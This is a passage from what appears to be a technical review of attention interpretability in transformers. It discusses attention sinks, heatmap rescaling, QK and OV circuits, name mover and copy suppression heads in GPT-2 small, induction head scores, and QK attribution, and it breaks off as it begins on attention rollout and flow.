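Gated attention lets the head's output shrink directly. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply the output by a sigmoid gate computed from the destination's own vector. The first token's average share of attention across layers fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. In models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity improved from 6.18 to 6.13 and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 69.07 to 70.20 per cent. The researchers narrowed the gated model's feed-forward networks to keep the number of parameters equal. They attribute part of the gain to the gate's non-linearity, so the improvement doesn't measure how much sinks harm performance.

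### Do sinks carry information?

Gu and colleagues provide the best evidence that a sink can contribute nothing. They added an extra key with its value fixed at zero, and it became a sink in 73 per cent of heads. The loss was 3.72, against 3.73 for the ordinary model. When they instead fixed the value at a vector of length 20, the extra key was a sink in only 1.5 per cent of heads, and the first token was again a sink in 26 per cent. Apparently, a key is less likely to become a sink if its value would add too much to the head's output.

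An ordinary sink's vector is short but not zero. Sun and colleagues found that the sinks in Llama-2-7B add nearly the same vector at every position and in different texts, so they act as a constant bias. In a left-to-right model, a fixed start marker can attend only to itself, so its transformed value vector is the same whatever text follows. The constant can still affect what the model computes, but it carries no information from the text.

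The weight on the sink can still vary between destinations, so the contribution α(i,j)·f(x_j) can mark some of them more strongly than others. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention Sinks* that models use this contribution as a tag. Tokens that attend to the same sink receive a common component, which later layers can use to treat them as a group. On this account, the information lies in which tokens attended to the sink, and a heatmap without the sink column would hide it.

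Other sinks can collect more information. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* cites earlier work in which punctuation marks drew large weights but also gathered context from the tokens before them. A full stop can attend to the whole preceding sentence, so later tokens that put a large weight on it could be receiving information about that sentence. BERT's separator could in principle do the same, so Clark and colleagues had to check where it attends.

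*Contribution Weights* (2026) challenges the idea that sinks are passive. In the models it examines, the sink's value vector points against those of other tokens, so it can cancel small contributions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of −0.1, while the other tokens share a weight of 0.1 and have a value of 1. Their contributions are −0.09 and 0.10, so the head's output is only 0.01. Because the sink actively brings the output closer to zero, this finding mostly refines the no-op account.

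### What to do with the sink column

In a raw heatmap of a model with sinks, most heads show a dark column at the first token and little else. People often leave that column out to make attention to the other tokens easier to see. Clark and colleagues did so for clarity in their picture of a head that links prepositions to their objects. Omitting the column becomes a problem when someone also rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, because this divides each of them by one minus the sink's weight. If the sink's weight is 0.98, every other weight becomes 50 times larger.

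The table gives an invented example of two heads, one nearly idle and one active. The transformed value vectors have lengths of 0.1 for the sink, 1 for "film" and 0.5 each for "the" and "was".

| Source | Idle head, weight | Idle head, weight × length | Active head, weight | Active head, weight × length | Either head, sink dropped and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.05 | 0.005 | – |
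| film | 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.57 | 0.570 | 0.60 |
| the | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.19 | 0.095 | 0.20 |
| was | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.19 | 0.095 | 0.20 |

After rescaling, the two heads have identical heatmaps, although the active head adds almost ten times as much of "film" to the destination. A colour scale that stretches to the largest remaining weight in each map has the same effect. Rescaling also shows weights the model never used, which are those this head would have if the sink disappeared. When Llama-2-13B lost the first tokens, it had a perplexity of 5,158.

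Dropping the column without rescaling avoids this, provided that all heads share one colour scale and the caption gives the sink's weight. Multiplying the weights by vector length is better, because it shows that the idle head writes little from any source. But lengths don't show whether contributions cancel, as −0.09 and 0.10 nearly do in the opposing sink example.

Newer designs change what a reader has to check. In gpt-oss, the model discards the extra term's share and doesn't rescale the rest, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, so each row's sum is the total weight the head gave to real tokens. Plotting software that rescales each row to add up to 1 would erase that information. With gated attention, the weights still add up to 1, but a head can spread them over sensible words while its gate is almost closed and lets little of its output through. The heatmap would have no sink column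 to indicate this, so the reader would also need the gate's values.

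## What does a head do with what it attends to?

A vector that a head takes from "Mary" could make a language model more likely to predict "Mary" next, less likely to do so, or more likely to predict some other word, regardless of the vector's length. Elhage and colleagues argue that attention weights can't show which effect the vector has, because one set of matrices determines where a head attends and another determines what it outputs.

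### Two separate circuits

Leaving out constants, the score before the softmax and the transformed value vector are

s(i,j) = (x_i W_Q)·(x_j W_K) / √d

f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O

The first line is the head's QK circuit and the second is its OV circuit. They share no parameters, which is why Elhage and colleagues call the choice of source "completely separable" from what the head moves. Reversing the sign of every number in W_O would leave the head's own heatmap the same for any given input, but the head would subtract every vector that it used to add.

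The separation also limits what a head can do. In one-layer transformers without feed-forward networks, Elhage and colleagues often found heads that made mistakes because of this limit. A head might attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raise the logits of "mind" and "bay" to help complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Because it takes the same vector from "keep" each time, it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

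"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a thought experiment for studying the OV circuit alone, in which the model runs twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses those recorded patterns regardless of the queries and keys. In a model with only attention layers and no normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so each token's contribution can be calculated exactly. This explains the output given the attention patterns, but not the patterns themselves, which might change if a word in the text changed.

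### The effect of one source on one logit

The logit of output y is h·W_y, and since the final vector h is a sum, the logit splits into one dot product for each vector added to it. Each source therefore has its own share of the logit through each head:

direct effect of source j on the logit of y = α(i,j)·(f(x_j)·W_y)

The number in brackets is what the logit of y would gain if the head attended only to source j. Unlike an attention weight, it can be negative. With the vectors W_y as the columns of a matrix W_U, the effects on all the logits together are α(i,j)·x_j W_V W_O W_U. (Elhage and colleagues treat vectors as columns and so write the product in the opposite order, W_U W_O W_V x_j.)

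In a one-layer model, x_j is the embedding of the token at position j, so the product can be calculated in advance for every token in the vocabulary. This gives a table with one row per source token and one column per output token, which comes to about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. Elhage and colleagues looked for the largest entries in these tables and in the corresponding tables for the QK circuit. In one case, attending from "K" to "Israel" raises the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

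The formula leaves out normalisation. Before computing the logits, GPT-2 divides the final vector by the standard deviation of its entries. Removing a head's output changes this divisor, which rescales the rest of the vector. The usual method, direct logit attribution, keeps the divisor at its original value. Suppose h·W_y is 100 and the divisor is 10, so the logit is 10. If one head supplies 2 of the 100, its effect with a fixed divisor is 0.2. But if removing the head lowers the divisor to 9.9, the logit becomes 98/9.9, or about 9.90, and the true effect is about 0.10.

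Errors of this size are common. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the formula with actual removal for every head in GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 texts. The average error was 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect (confidence interval 30 to 66 per cent). The error was zero in a version they had retrained to work without normalisation. The problem is smaller when only the difference between two similar logits matters, because a change in the divisor rescales both by the same factor.

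The formula also leaves out later layers, which can use a head's output. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports that all but one of the heads in the first nine layers of GPT-2 small have small direct effects on the loss. The formula is therefore mainly useful for heads near the output. Because of context mixing, an effect there can be attributed to a position, but not necessarily to the word at that position.

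### Raising or lowering the attended word

Two heads with identical attention heatmaps can have opposite effects on the output. Suppose two heads in the last layer each put a weight of 0.8 on "Mary" and the remaining 0.2 on a sink that contributes nothing. With a weight of 1, the first head would add 5 to the logit of "Mary" and the second would subtract 5, so with a weight of 0.8 the first adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the second subtracts 4. If "Mary" and "John" would otherwise be equally likely, the first head alone would make "Mary" about 55 times as likely as "John", and the second alone would do the reverse.

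Multiplying the weights by vector length is a cruder correction, and it doesn't help here if the two vectors are equally long. Elhage and colleagues do this in the interactive diagrams for their two-layer model. The "value-weighted" patterns multiply each attention weight by the length of the source's value vector to show "how big a vector is moved from each position". But the diagrams use the length of v_j before W_O is applied, so they share the weakness of Bricken and Pehlevan's measurements. They also don't show whether a contribution is positive or negative.

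For one head, Elhage and colleagues also display a "logit effect", which is how much the head's whole output raises or lowers the logit of the actual next token. This is a single number for each destination, so it doesn't separate the contributions of different sources. A heatmap of α(i,j)·(f(x_j)·W_y) would show each source's contribution and its sign, but each output y would need its own heatmap.

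For a one-layer model, the table of token effects shows whether a head tends to raise or lower the words it attends to. The diagonal holds the effect of each token on its own logit. If most of these entries are positive, the head usually makes an attended word more likely, which Elhage and colleagues call copying. They summarise the table with its eigenvalues. Call the table M, and let v be a list of numbers, one per token, that describes a mixture of tokens. If

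v M = λ·v

then v is an eigenvector (here a row vector) and λ its eigenvalue. When λ is a positive real number, attending to the mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. In practice, an eigenvector has both positive and negative entries, so it might contrast singular words with plural ones, with each group raising its own members and lowering the other's. A random matrix would have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many would be complex numbers.

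By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models copied, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables directly. They warn, though, that positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. An invented vocabulary of two tokens shows why:

| Attended token | Effect on logit of A | Effect on logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +3 |
| B | −2 | +4 |

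The eigenvalues of this table are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to A makes A less likely. This is possible because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (2, −3), are not at right angles. Eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 3, so positive eigenvalues mean that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not as proof.

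Negative eigenvalues suggest the opposite of copying. Elhage and colleagues mention heads with large negative eigenvalues that mostly attend to the current token, and suggest that these heads may delete information from the residual stream to free space for other layers. A heatmap of such a head would mostly highlight the current word at each position, and a reader could easily conclude that the head preserves the word.

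### Heads for and against the right name

GPT-2 small contains both heads from the "Mary" example, or ones much like them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave the right name, here "Mary", a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of cases. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher.

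To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output at the last position with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the change reach the logits directly or through feed-forward networks, but not through other attention heads. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero) clearly reduced the correct name's lead, while replacing 10.7 or 11.10 increased it. They call the first group name mover heads and the second negative name mover heads.

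The name mover heads gave the right name an average weight of 0.59. Across 500 samples, the weight on a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how far the head's output pointed towards that name's logit. This calculation ignored the final normalisation, but more careful approximations gave similar results. Some correlation is built in, because the weight is a factor of the output. A value this high also requires f(x_j)·W_y to be fairly similar from one name to the next. At a correlation of 0.81, the weight would account for about two thirds of the variation in the head's effect on the name, and a heatmap of the weights would be a decent guide to that effect.

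Wang and colleagues also tested the OV circuit without using the attention pattern. They took the vector at each of 1,000 names after the first feed-forward network, passed it through a head's OV circuit as if the head attended only to that name, and checked whether the name's logit was among the five highest. It was for over 95 per cent of names in all three name mover heads, compared with under 20 per cent in an average head. For the negative heads, they reversed the sign of the OV circuit first, and the name was in the top five 98 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for an average head.

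In other respects, the negative heads behave like the name movers, and they also attend to names. Head 10.7 works against the answer "Mary", but its heatmap highlights "Mary" just before the model predicts it, so someone looking at the heatmap would naturally conclude that the head supports that answer.

Removing the negative heads confirms this, but the effect is clear only when both are removed. Wang and colleagues isolated a circuit of 26 heads that performs most of the task, with a lead of about 3.10 for the right name. The lead was 3.13 without head 11.10, 3.27 without head 10.7, and 4.07 without both. McDougall and colleagues explain that the two heads do the same job, and that 11.10 often makes up for the loss of 10.7. Removing one head at a time can therefore hide what each of them does.

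### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction increases the training loss sharply. McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that when earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. They call this copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and makes the word less likely, which makes the correct continuation, "war", more likely.

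They tested the two circuits separately. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. On real text, the same was true in 78 per cent of cases where the head gave a source token a weight above 10 per cent. For the QK circuit, they set the query to the direction that represents predicting a given token and compared the scores of all possible source tokens. The predicted token itself scored highest for 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary.

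To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues built a stripped-down version of it. At each destination they kept only the 5 per cent of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of these contributions they kept only the part that lowers the source token's own logit, and they replaced everything else with averages. They then measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from the originals, using the KL divergence, and compared this with the effect of replacing the head's entire direct contribution with its average:

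share explained = 1 − D(stripped-down head) / D(head removed)

If the stripped-down head left the output unchanged, the share would be 100 per cent. The table gives the result and several variants.

| What they tested | Share explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Both restrictions, KL divergence | 76.9 |
| Only the restriction on what the head writes | 81.1 |
| Only the restriction on sources | 95.2 |
| Both restrictions, average change in loss | 82 |
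| Both restrictions, average size of the change in loss | 45 |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted words alone | 25 |
| The same, with related words and a learned correction per token | 61 |

McDougall and colleagues say that copy suppression makes up 76.9 per cent of the head's role, which is probably too precise. Measuring the average size of the change in loss gives a much lower figure. This measure counts the head's effects on individual predictions even when they cancel out over the dataset, which they often would, because the head makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better. When they applied the same kind of restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, many also scored above 50 per cent, so a high score is not specific to copy suppression.

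The last two rows show that where the head attends is less completely explained than what it writes. The stripped-down head kept its original attention weights on the sources that passed the filter. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the weights using only the direction in the residual stream that represents each predicted word, they recovered just 25 per cent of the effect. Some other part of the query also influences the attention, and they could not say what that part represents.

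There is strong evidence that head 10.7 suppresses the words it attends to, making the model less likely to predict them, because tests on the model's parameters and on real text agree. The words it doesn't suppress much are mostly function words, such as "of" and "the". The head also suppresses related forms. In 42 per cent of the cases with a large attention weight, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90 per cent of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close variant, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

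Copy suppression also helps explain a puzzling result in Wang and colleagues' experiments. When they removed all three name mover heads, the right name's lead fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads made up for most of the loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of this recovery to the two negative heads. With the name movers gone, earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less. Most of the rest comes from other heads that begin to copy the name.

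### Reading a pattern when the OV circuit is known

An attention pattern is much more informative once researchers know what the head writes. A name mover head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" is raising the logit of "Mary", whereas head 10.7 lowers that logit when it attends the same way. Strong attention to "Mary" from 10.7 also suggests that earlier layers were already predicting "Mary". Elhage and colleagues accept reading patterns directly in this limited sense. They consider patterns "straightforwardly interpretable" for heads that act alone in an attention-only model, and think the difficulty arises when heads affect one another's queries, keys or values.

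A head can affect a different word from the one it attends to, so a plus or minus sign for each head can't capture what we need to know about its OV circuit. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) describes heads that attend to the subject of a relation and raise the logit of its object, much as attending to "Israel" raised "nes" in the one-layer model. The heatmap would highlight the subject, and a reader who assumed the head was copying would look for its effect on the wrong word.

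A head's effect may also differ between kinds of text. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) examines heads that help a model give a correct fact when the prompt contradicts it. The findings suggest that these heads suppress copying in general, rather than detecting false statements, since strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts. For example, if a prompt wrongly places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a head that attends to "Rome" and lowers that word's logit helps the model answer "Paris". If the prompt correctly says "Paris", the same head could attend to "Paris" and make the right answer less likely. Campregher and colleagues also found that the behaviour of such heads depends on the subject matter, and more so in larger models.

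Most of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, McDougall and colleagues found two heads whose QK circuits match copy suppression. Both were among the three heads that most reduced the model's preference for the correct name. They found weaker examples in Pythia, another family of language models. Wang and colleagues found that, as in GPT-2 small, only a few heads in GPT-2 medium directly affect the answer, but some of these don't attend to either name. Knowing how the OV circuit treats names would not be enough to interpret those heads' attention patterns.

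## Can a head's function be read from where it attends?

Attention to "Mary" doesn't distinguish the name mover heads from head 10.7, but other patterns are distinctive enough to identify a head's function fairly reliably. The best-known example is the pattern of the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before.

### A score that finds induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes a mechanism that needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position. When the current token is A, the later head can then attend to the token B that followed an earlier A and raise B's logit. In "The cat sat on the mat. The", it would attend to "cat" and make "cat" more likely to come next.

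"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by two properties, prefix matching and copying, both tested on a repeated sequence of random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In copying, it raises the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, ordinary associations between words can't explain where the head attends.

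Researchers measure prefix matching from attention weights alone. For each repeated token, they take the head's weight on the token that followed the earlier occurrence, then average these weights. A perfect head scores 1. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3 per cent of the 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. The paper treats a high score as enough to identify an induction head, arguing that less relevant heads often copy tokens too, but high prefix matching is specific to induction heads. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) still uses the score as a proxy, in a model that handles both speech and text.

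*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) also requires a positive copying score, calculated from eigenvalues. The copying score helps because a copy suppression head such as 10.7 could attend to the same places as an induction head in a repeated sequence. It could then get a high prefix-matching score while making the repeated token less likely.

The score can also miss heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool for viewing one head's attention over a wide range of ordinary text, and applies it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reports induction heads at all depths, but many in the middle layers match something other than an identical token. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copies the line break. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, or the first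 items of two lists. The score doesn't detect these matches, so a head with a low score may still be an induction head.

A test on artificial text can also go wrong in the other direction. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) looked for heads in GPT-2 small that detect whether a token has occurred before. Head 3.0 gave the first occurrence of a repeated token 51 times the baseline attention. Its false alarms also rose with the number of different tokens in the text, almost exactly as a formula for such detectors predicts (R² = 0.99). But the texts with more different tokens were also longer. When Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens, the head gave a false alarm for every new token, whether the text had 5 different tokens or 180. The head attends to earlier text in general, and Balogh stopped classifying it as a repeated-token detector.

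### Several functions in one head

Earlier research at Anthropic had identified a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. When Luger and colleagues looked at its attention on ordinary text, they found that it also attends from the second part of a split number or long word to the first. For example, it attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

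To test whether these were all one behaviour, they compared the head's queries, keys and outputs, using principal component analysis to find the directions in which the vectors vary most. The three kinds of case formed separate clusters in each set of vectors. One head can serve unrelated functions because its output has many dimensions, and later layers can respond to some and ignore others.

The attention patterns are a good guide to what this head does. Luger and colleagues could assign most of the examples they saw to one of the three behaviours. But the patterns pointed to a slightly wrong rule. The model splits all the years from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and nothing in the examples suggested that the head treated some of them differently. When the researchers tried one year after another in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

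The usual check on a heatmap is to remove the head, but the result is also harder to interpret when the head has several functions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, points out that removing such a head shows that it matters but not which of its functions was needed.

Attention heads may normally divide their attention among several types of operation. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in the language model Mistral-7B into types of operation by which tokens received it. With attention sinks excluded, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the median head's attention. This figure depends on how finely the categories divide the tokens, and it describes where heads attend rather than what they write. But it suggests that a label such as "induction head"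 often covers only part of what a head does.

A function may also be spread over several heads, and then no single head's pattern would show it. In *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacements for attention layers. Each component of a replacement could combine several heads' patterns to move information. When they restricted every component to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active components for the same accuracy. They count this as evidence that functions are spread across heads. Luger and colleagues suspect the same but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

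### Why a head attended where it did

To go beyond a list of attended words, researchers need to know what in the vectors produced the attention. Anthropic's main method for tracing a model's computation originally left this out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a separately trained network to break the model's activations into features, which are directions that stand for recognisable properties, such as "this token is a first name". An attribution graph then shows how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

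The method makes these influences linear by freezing the attention patterns, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment, so it doesn't explain the patterns themselves. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the heads attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases the omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

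Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap with QK attribution. They write the vector at each position as a sum of features plus a remainder:

x_i = Σ_m a_m(i)·u_m + r_i

Here u_m is the direction of feature m and a_m(i) is how active it is at position i. The remainder r_i contains a constant and whatever the features fail to capture. Because the score before the softmax is a product of two such vectors, it multiplies out into one term for each pair of features:

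s(i,j) = Σ_m Σ_n a_m(i)·a_n(j)·(u_m W_Q)·(u_n W_K) / √d + terms with r_i or r_j

When feature m is active at the destination and feature n at the source, a large positive term strengthens the head's attention and a negative term reduces it.

In one of their examples, the prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two pairs of features contribute strongly to the attention score between the last "Mary" and the earlier "Sue", while the cross terms between them are weak. The table shows this kind of calculation with invented numbers. Rows are components at the destination "Mary", and columns are components at the source "Sue".

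| | "token after Mary" | "name of an aunt or uncle" | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Remainder | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The nine terms add up to a score of 4.5. If the only other source has a score of 3.5, "Sue" gets an attention weight of 0.73. Without the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sue", the middle column disappears, so the score falls to 2.5 and the weight to 0.27. An attention heatmap would show the 0.73 but not the two reasons for it.

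Kamath and colleagues tried this kind of removal on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. In 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, they removed the corresponding feature from the keys at "Sally" and left everything else those heads read unchanged. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is direct evidence that the feature affected the output through attention. They had to change many heads because others compensated. When they froze the other heads' patterns, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

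The method can also reveal differences that a heatmap averaged over heads could hide. When the model has to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from "yellow" to "banana". When the question says "red" instead, a different set of heads attends from "red" to "banana". The first set responds to a match between colour and fruit and writes features for a plausible statement, while the second responds to a mismatch and writes features for a false one. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

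However, QK attribution explains an attention score, not the weights that a heatmap shows. If the competing source in the example had a score of 6.5 instead of 3.5, the weight on "Sue" would be 0.12, although all nine terms would be the same. Explaining the weight therefore also requires explaining the scores of the competing sources. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms in those scores, including negative terms that keep attention away from a token, but they have to find the important ones by hand. The number of terms is also a problem, because with a hundred active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs to consider for a single source and destination.

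Many current models also rotate their queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the score depends partly on positions, which the features in the residual stream don't record. An explanation in terms of features also leaves open where those features came from. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to the option marked by "correct answer" features. They could not fully trace how the model had decided which answer was correct, because much of the relevant information was in the remainder.

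### Attention to features that the words don't show

Luger and colleagues examined one of these answer-selection heads on ordinary text. None of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions, and the attention patterns gave only a vague idea of the head's function. Principal component analysis didn't help either, since the vectors formed one continuous cloud.

QK attribution suggested a more general function. In a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, the head matched a destination that was about to produce some content with a source that the model had marked as relevant to it. The specific features differed each time. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is a single broad function, but they are not fully convinced. They have examined only a handful of examples, and they don't have a description precise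 enough to test on every text.

Another head, in the middle layers, attends mostly between places and people. Its patterns on ordinary text were confusing, so the researchers wrote their own sentences. When one sentence listed countries as being in Europe, the head attended from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only country listed that is not in Europe. They then generated 185 sentences that each named five cities and claimed that all were in one country, though one was not. In 98 per cent of these sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

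The head's parameters fit this behaviour. After subtracting averages, Luger and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each country's query and the cities' keys, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The similarity averaged −0.47 for a country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the query and key matrices reverse the sign.

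On ordinary text the rule was much less clear. Some examples didn't involve places, and others had attention between places in the same region. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of what the head does. A result of 98 per cent on sentences built to show one behaviour is weak evidence of how much of the head's attention that behaviour explains.

One puzzling example turned out to fit. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The largest term in the QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written Zambian features at "a". This is a simple case of context mixing, which nobody could have inferred from the word "a".

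When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. Since "a" comes earlier in the text, its vector stayed the same, so the drop came from the new place name at the destination. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, well above the weight for Zambia but far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the attention from "Ivory".

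### Different patterns that solve the same task

Nobody knows in advance which attention patterns could solve a language model's task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, chose a task simple enough to work this out. The model reads brackets of several types and must predict which can come next. "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not, so the model has to know which opening bracket is the last unmatched one. The obvious solution is for a head to attend to that bracket, and earlier researchers had designed such heads and reported seeing them.

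Wen and colleagues studied transformers with two layers, in which the first layer supplies only each bracket's type and its depth of nesting. They proved that, under mild conditions, a model that predicts perfectly at every length must make matching brackets cancel in the second layer. Apart from a component that normalisation removes,

exp(s(i,open))·f(x_open) + exp(s(i,close))·f(x_close) = 0

for every matching pair and every closing bracket i from which the head attends. The proof works by inserting more and more copies of a matched pair into a text, which should not affect what comes next. If each pair left some remainder, the remainders would eventually swamp everything else, and the model would lose track of the bracket it needs.

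The condition ties the scores to the transformed value vectors but still lets the head attend in many ways, including equally to every token. With equal weights, each closing bracket's vector only has to be the negative of its partner's. After "([]", the vectors for "[" and "]" cancel, so only "(" still contributes. A feed-forward network can then compute that the next closing bracket must be ")". The heatmap would be uniform even though the head supplies the information the model needs. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with fixed equal weights reached over 99 per cent accuracy.

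Ordinary training didn't favour the obvious pattern either. Small two-layer models with one head per layer, trained from 40 random starts, all predicted the closing bracket correctly at least 97 per cent of the time on texts like those in training. On one text of 16 brackets, the average squared difference between two models' second-layer attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

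A tidy attention pattern can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to repeat its input, which it did with over 96 per cent accuracy. One layer attended to closing brackets, a pattern that looks meaningful but has nothing to do with copying. The model could copy each token through the residual stream, without moving information between positions.

These results show that we can't generally infer the algorithm behind an attention pattern from the pattern itself, or infer a particular pattern from good performance. They are weaker evidence about heads in trained language models, because the theorem shows that a wide range of solutions exists but doesn't show that training will find them all. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer as the theorem assumes, the average difference between trained models fell to 0.24 for one choice of first layer, although other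 choices and learning rates produced different patterns. The freely trained models also did much worse on texts of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had not fully learned the rule the theorem is about.

Language models seem to converge more than these small networks did, at least on some functions. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form early in training in models of every size with more than one layer. Wen and colleagues say their findings don't contradict this kind of research, which studies the circuits of particular models and can examine value vectors and outputs as well as attention patterns.

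## Can attention be traced through many layers back to the input?

Attention heads move information between positions, so a heatmap of a later layer's attention doesn't score the input words themselves. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, a head that attended from "Ivory" to "a" picked up Zambian features that an earlier head had written at "a". To score the words, researchers have to trace attention back down through the layers, and since 2020 they have mostly used two simple methods, rollout and flow.

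### How much of a word stays at its own position

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT-base on 408 pairs of sentences, with an average of 58 tokens per pair. Let e_j be the vector at position j after some layer, and x_i the input embedding of token i. They took the derivative of e_j with respect to each x_i, which shows how strongly a small change in that token would change the vector, and turned the sizes into shares:

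share of token i = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖

The table shows what happens to the share of the position's own token.

| After layer | Median share of own token (%) | Positions where another token has a larger share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 18 |
| 12 | 10.7 | 30 |

If all 58 tokens had equal shares, each would have 1.7 per cent, so a word still stands out at its own position. But in the last layer, a weight of 0.5 on "waste" applies to a vector in which "waste" itself typically has a share of less than 15 per cent. Most of the rest comes from nearby words, although distant words gain ground in the later layers. (The shares describe sensitivity to small changes, and adding up lengths ignores any effects that cancel, so they are only a rough measure of what a vector contains.)

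In a second experiment, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn each vector from the last layer back into an input embedding, then picked the closest embedding in the same text. This found the right token 93 per cent of the time. The two experiments' results are compatible despite seeming to conflict, because a vector can contain enough information to tell which of 58 tokens it started from even when most of its content comes from elsewhere. The way vectors encode the original token also changes across layers. A map trained only on the first layer recovered fewer than 70 per cent of the tokens in the last two layers.

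### Multiplying the layers, or treating them as pipes

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout and flow as ways to turn the weights of all layers into one score per input token. Both methods start by averaging the attention patterns of all heads in a layer into a single table P. They then allow for the residual connection by giving each position's old vector the same weight as what the heads write:

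A = ½·P + ½·I

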